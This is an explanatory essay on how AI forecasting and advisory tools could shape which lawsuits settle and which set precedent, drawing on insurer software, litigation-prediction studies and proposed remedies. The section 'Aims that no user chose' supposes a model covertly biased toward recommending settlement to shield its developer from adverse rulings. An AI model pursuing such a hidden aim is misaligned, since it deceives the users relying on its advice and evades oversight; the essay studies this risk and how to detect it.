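An AI system that handles a million disputes can compare far more cases than any lawyer. Its effect on the law depends on whose aims it serves. It may serve one company that uses it to manage its cases, or many unrelated people who take its advice for their own purposes. It might also pursue an aim that its users did not set, because its developer built that aim in or because the aim emerged during training.

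Companies already use AI on their own cases, and unrelated clients get advice from the same few models. There is no public evidence of an AI system steering lawsuits toward an aim its users did not set, so any account of how one might do so is conjecture.

### Insurers and injury lawyers

Insurers have used software to value injury claims since the 1990s. *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* (Engstrom and Engstrom, 2023) describes the best-known program, Colossus. A claims adjuster enters details of the accident, the injury, the treatment and the claimant's lawyer, and the program suggests a settlement range. Consultants for the insurer Allstate reported that payments fell by about 20 percent on claims evaluated with Colossus. Critics accused some insurers of adjusting the program to produce low offers. An investigation of Allstate that ended in 2010 found no systemic underpayment,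 though the company paid $10 million and agreed to change its claims handling.

Walmart, a law firm and a technology company developed tools that forecast the outcome and cost of employment and slip-and-fall cases. With these forecasts, a company can settle with people who have strong claims and good lawyers, and fight the rest. Engstrom and Engstrom call the result "the litigation of losers" and think it is almost certainly already skewing the law. They infer this from Galanter's theory and from what the tools can do, without comparing settled cases to contested ones.

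The skew could affect awards as well as rules. In many states, judges decide whether an award is reasonable by comparing it with earlier awards for similar injuries. If mostly weak claims reach judgment, the earlier awards will be low, and they will pull later ones down.

Insurers' main advantage is their records of private settlements, which claimants' lawyers cannot look up, but this advantage may be shrinking. *Insurers, Plaintiff Bar Wage AI Arms Race*, an Insurance Thought Leadership article by a legal technology company's product director, reports that the company EvenUp has pooled settlement data from more than 2,000 plaintiffs' firms. In January 2026, the startup Mighty launched an AI agent that negotiates injury settlements for consumers.

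Reports differ on how far insurers have adopted AI. Claims Journal's *AI Is Reshaping Insurance* (2026) describes their use of it as past the experimental stage. Insurance Thought Leadership cites a finding by the consultancy Bain that 78 percent of property and casualty insurers used generative AI but only 4 percent had scaled it meaningfully.

Plaintiffs' firms also use AI and large datasets to test their arguments. Insurance Journal's *The Big Data/AI ‘Revolution’ Is Driving Up Verdicts, Settlements* (2026) reports that some firms try different versions of a case on as many as 1,200 online mock jurors, who cost less than $60 each. In one child abuse case, the defendant offered $15 million. The mock juries' results suggested that even a poor outcome at trial would bring $77 million, and the real jury awarded $485 million. That example comes from a book by lawyers who promote the method.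 In a Massachusetts trial in May 2026, however, a firm with detailed data on each potential juror won less than a tenth of what it asked for.

PYMNTS's *AI Is Making Litigation Profitable at Smaller Claim Sizes* (2026) cites a defense lawyer who said that plaintiffs' firms also use AI to find and concentrate on the cases most likely to produce enormous verdicts. Insurers have the most reason to settle these cases, so AI on both sides may lead to larger settlements for strong claims without bringing more of them before an appeals court.

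### Twenty cases out of a million

A hypothetical example shows the most that case selection could achieve. Suppose a company faces a million disputes, and one in a thousand turns on an unsettled legal rule. Its chances of winning these 1,000 disputes are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. If it fights 20 of them at random, it should win about half. If it can rank all 1,000 perfectly by its chance of winning, fight the best 20 and settle the rest, it should win about 99 percent of those 20 before the same judges.

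The number of disputes matters because a company with 40,000 would have only 40 that depend on an unsettled rule. If it fought the 20 strongest of those, it would win about 75 percent of them.

The advantage shrinks under more realistic assumptions, as the table illustrates with invented figures.

| Situation | Rulings | Favorable to the company |
|---|---|---|
| The company fights 20 cases at random | 20 | 50% |
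| It fights the best 20, with perfect forecasts | 20 | 99% |
| Half of its forecasts are worthless, and it can't tell which | 20 | 75% |
| Forecasts are perfect, but claimants drop any claim with less than a 20 percent chance | 20 | 79% |
| Forecasts are perfect, but one claimant in ten refuses to settle | 118 | 57% |
| Forecasts are perfect, but other parties obtain 200 rulings, half of them favorable | 220 | 54% |
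| Half of the forecasts are worthless, one claimant in ten refuses to settle, and other parties obtain 200 rulings | 318 | 51% |

In the last row, the company does barely better than chance. But the percentages don't account for timing. If the company's 20 rulings come first, later judges may follow them, as Albiston feared would happen with early family-leave opinions. The percentages also don't account for how useful each win is. A court can decide a very one-sided case without saying much about the disputed rule, while in the model by Dutz and colleagues, close cases can set the most useful precedents.

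Forecasts of real lawsuits are often wrong. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, trained a model on about 82,000 civil cases and tested it on about 20,000 later ones. At each new filing, the model estimated whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. It was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for always guessing a settlement.

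The model was much more accurate on the filings, about one in twenty, where it put the chance of a win or a loss above 90 percent. Of those forecasts, 95 to 97 percent were correct. A company that needs only 20 cases out of 1,000 could therefore benefit from a model whose forecasts are mostly uncertain, as long as its confident forecasts are reliable.

The model probably can't confidently forecast the cases that set new rules. Intellectual property and corporate disputes were among the hardest to predict, and adding details about the facts, judges and lawyers barely improved forecasts in the hardest cases. Lera and colleagues did not separate settled from unsettled legal questions, so the claim that unsettled ones are harder to forecast is an inference.

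Supreme Court forecasts raise a similar doubt. The model in Stiglitz's *The Predictable Court* (2026) correctly forecast 82 percent of 56 cases from the 2024 term. Always guessing that the justices would reverse the lower court would have been right 73 percent of the time. Without information from oral argument, the model's accuracy fell to 71 percent. Parties usually decide whether to settle or appeal long before oral argument, so the lower figure is more relevant to case selection.

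*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four general-purpose models from 2025 on the next term's cases. It found that standard measures overstated the models' ability, because much of their accuracy in forecasting votes reflected the justices' usual ideological divisions. Newer models may do better.

### How AI could change settlement and the pace of legal change

If forecasts became reliable, they would affect which disputes reach court. *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations* (Gans, 2024) models a dispute in which either side can buy a perfect forecast of the verdict.

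In the earlier example, a $100,000 claim would cost each side $20,000 to try. If the claimant sees a 75 percent chance of winning and the company puts that chance at 25 percent, they disagree too much to settle. The claimant could then buy a forecast. If it is favorable, the claimant shows it to the company, which pays about $100,000. If the claimant keeps it secret, the company infers that it was unfavorable and offers nothing, so the claimant gives up.

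When the two sides already agree on the odds, they settle before anyone pays for a forecast. When they disagree, an accurate forecast can lead them to settle. Either way, there is no trial or ruling, so widespread use of accurate forecasts would leave courts with fewer chances to set precedents.

Gans does not include precedent in the model, but a rule stake would give a company that learns it will win a reason to hide this. If the company discloses it, the claimant drops the case and there is no ruling. If the company says nothing, the claimant may take its silence as a sign of weakness and keep pursuing the case, as the company wants. This is an inference from the model, and claimants who understood the tactic would be more cautious.

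Thompson (2024) argues in *AI and the law* that AI can help lawyers write contracts that cover more situations, which prevents some disputes, but also makes lawsuits cheaper, so the net effect on contract and property law is uncertain. Two drivers who collide have no contract that AI could have improved, so Thompson expects more lawsuits over accidents and other injuries. Relying on Rubin and Priest, Thompson predicts that this area of law will become efficient sooner.

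That prediction depends on who can wait for a better rule. In the earlier example, a pipe maker expected a favorable rule to last only two years, so a challenge was worth $24,000 but cost $50,000. If AI cut the cost to $20,000, the pipe maker would go to court, while the homeowners would still have little reason to defend the old rule. Cheaper litigation could therefore move the law faster toward the repeat player's preferred rule, even if that rule is inefficient.

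Stiglitz worries that forecasts could slow legal change. A forecasting model learns from past decisions, so it may miss a coming break with precedent. Stiglitz thinks such a model would probably have predicted that the NAACP would lose *Brown*. If parties relied too heavily on such forecasts, courts would have fewer opportunities to reconsider old rules. The NAACP's lawyers went ahead despite their own doubts, so Stiglitz expects change to slow rather than stop. One-shotters who mainly want compensation would have more reason to follow a discouraging forecast than an organization with a large rule stake.

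### When many people ask the same model

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents that do legal work to run on a handful of underlying models, because the leading models perform notably better than the rest. Agents that seem independent could then share the same biases and mistakes. Kolt is mainly concerned with AI that drafts laws and judicial opinions, but the argument also applies to advice about lawsuits.

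Suppose 1,000 tenants have the same doubtful term in their leases, and any adviser has a 1 percent chance of recommending a test case. If the tenants have 1,000 independent advisers, at least one will almost certainly recommend it. If they all ask one model and it gives everyone the same answer, there is a 99 percent chance that none of them gets that advice and a 1 percent chance that all of them do. Real models vary their answers and tenants' circumstances differ, so the actual correlation would be weaker, though Kolt does not measure it.

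This could happen even if the advice is good for every tenant. If a lawsuit is worth $500 to each tenant and the landlord offers $600, a loyal adviser would recommend that each of 1,000 tenants accept. Nobody would challenge the lease term, and the landlord could keep using it.

Legal ethics rules limit deliberate coordination, because each client decides whether to settle and a lawyer who follows an AI model's recommendation still owes loyalty to that client. But many lawyers can still independently give the same honest advice, and people who consult a chatbot directly may have no lawyer. The rules also do little to restrain insurers, because liability policies usually let the insurer decide whether to settle claims against its customers.

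A shared model could also give one-shotters some of a repeat player's advantages. It can draw on many similar disputes and make a small claim cheaper to pursue. Engstrom and Engstrom report that the median jury award in a car-accident case was about $17,000 in 2005, which would earn the lawyer only about $5,500. If preparing for trial takes $8,000 worth of the lawyer's time, the insurer knows that the lawyer has little reason to refuse a low offer. If AI cuts the preparation to $4,000, less than the fee, the threat of a trial becomes believable.

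AI advice can also damage a good claim. According to Stanford Law School's *Legal AI’s Legibility Problem*, more than 1,700 legal cases have involved facts, cases or laws that AI made up. A person without a lawyer is less likely to notice such errors.

### Aims that no user chose

AI developers have been sued over copyright and chatbot injuries, so they have a stake in some of the rules their models give advice about. A developer could train its model to recommend settlement slightly more often when a case might produce a ruling against AI companies. A similar tendency could emerge in training without anyone intending it. Each user would see only one recommendation, which might look sensible.

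Suppose the model would normally recommend settlement in 60 percent of such cases, and the bias raises this to 70 percent. A law firm with 20 cases would see about 14 recommendations to settle instead of 12, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone with records of 1,000 cases would see about 700 instead of 600, which would almost never happen by chance. They would still need a good estimate of the normal rate, because the cases might have changed.

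The system would also need people to cooperate. Kolt notes that AI agents lack legal personhood and standing, so they cannot sue in their own name. The user could reject the advice to settle, the opponent could reject the offer, and other people with different advisers could bring the same question to court. An AI system might therefore delay an unwanted ruling more easily than secure a wanted one, though this too is an inference.

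Kolt worries that AI agents may increasingly help write, interpret and enforce the rules that apply to them. In one of Kolt's examples, several Claude models helped draft the "Constitution" that Anthropic uses to guide Claude. The document is not law, and Anthropic invited the models to contribute, so the example is not evidence that an AI system sought influence over its own rules.

### AI systems that take their norms from courts

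Biased precedents could also affect how AI systems behave outside court. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare the goals designers give an AI system to a contract. No contract covers every situation, so courts and social norms fill the gaps. A worker hired to carry boxes knows to avoid a vase in the way, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes might knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building AI systems that can fill such gaps as people do, with help from a community's norms and legal institutions.

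If an AI system learns those norms partly from court decisions, selective settlement could distort what it learns. A system that learned from the early family-leave opinions Albiston studied might conclude that employers owe workers less than judges would have required if they had also ruled on the settled claims. This is an inference from Albiston's argument, not an experimental result.

AI advice could also create a feedback loop if it influences which cases reach judgment and developers train later models on those judgments. Kolt calls a related problem, in which AI agents help create the law that is supposed to guide them, "dizzyingly circular".

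Human lawyers learn from the same unrepresentative opinions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield have in mind a wider set of norms than published decisions. An AI system could learn from statutes, ordinary business practice and judges' reasoning, as well as from who won. But the same mistake could spread further if millions of people relied on one model that had learned it.

### Possible remedies

The law professor Stephen Yeazell has proposed a public database of settlements that would record where people sued, how much they claimed and how much they received. Claimants could use it to check an insurer's offer, and researchers could compare the cases companies settled to the ones they fought. To detect an effect on precedent, researchers would also need the database to record the legal question in each dispute, because they can't tell from the amount of a settlement whether an important rule was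 at stake.

Engstrom and Engstrom doubt that such a database can be built. About half of injury claims by people with lawyers end before anyone files a suit, and many lawsuits end with a dismissal that doesn't disclose the settlement terms. Courts tracking their own records would miss these settlements. A legislature could require insurers to report them, but some claimants want privacy, and large companies would probably analyze the public data better than individuals could.

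Engstrom and Engstrom also considered publicly funded forecasting tools but concluded that courts lack the settlement data to build them. They expect judges to manage the effects of legal technology case by case under existing rules of procedure.

Courts could also require parties to disclose who controls the decision to settle, much as they require groups filing amicus briefs to disclose who paid for the briefs. This could reveal that one insurer or investor controlled settlement in many apparently separate cases. Disclosure would be less useful when unrelated people consult the same model, because nobody controls all of their decisions. A regulator could learn more by asking the model's developer how often the model recommends settlement on different legal questions. Developers would need to report totals without revealing clients' confidential information.

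Existing checks on insurers' AI may help a customer who received an unfair offer, but they would not necessarily reveal an effect on precedent. Insurance Thought Leadership reports that at least 25 states and Washington, D.C., have adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which calls for written oversight programs, notice to consumers and tests for bias. According to Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, lawyers for policyholders recommend demanding insurers' AI training data in coverage lawsuits.

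Limits on vacatur would matter most if forecasts remain unreliable. Suppose a company wins 15 of the 20 cases it chooses to litigate. If it can pay to have three of its five defeats vacated, the share of remaining rulings in its favor rises from 75 to 88 percent. A company with nearly perfect forecasts would settle the cases it was going to lose, so it would have almost no defeats to erase, and limits on vacatur cannot produce the rulings those settlements prevented.

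Appeals courts could also make it harder for parties to settle in response to the judges they draw. Stiglitz points out that courts control when they announce which judges will hear a case. The D.C. Circuit chose to announce its panels earlier, partly because it thought its workload would fall if some parties settled to avoid certain judges. Later announcements would give a repeat player less opportunity to settle after learning who the judges are, but the judges would probably have more cases to decide.
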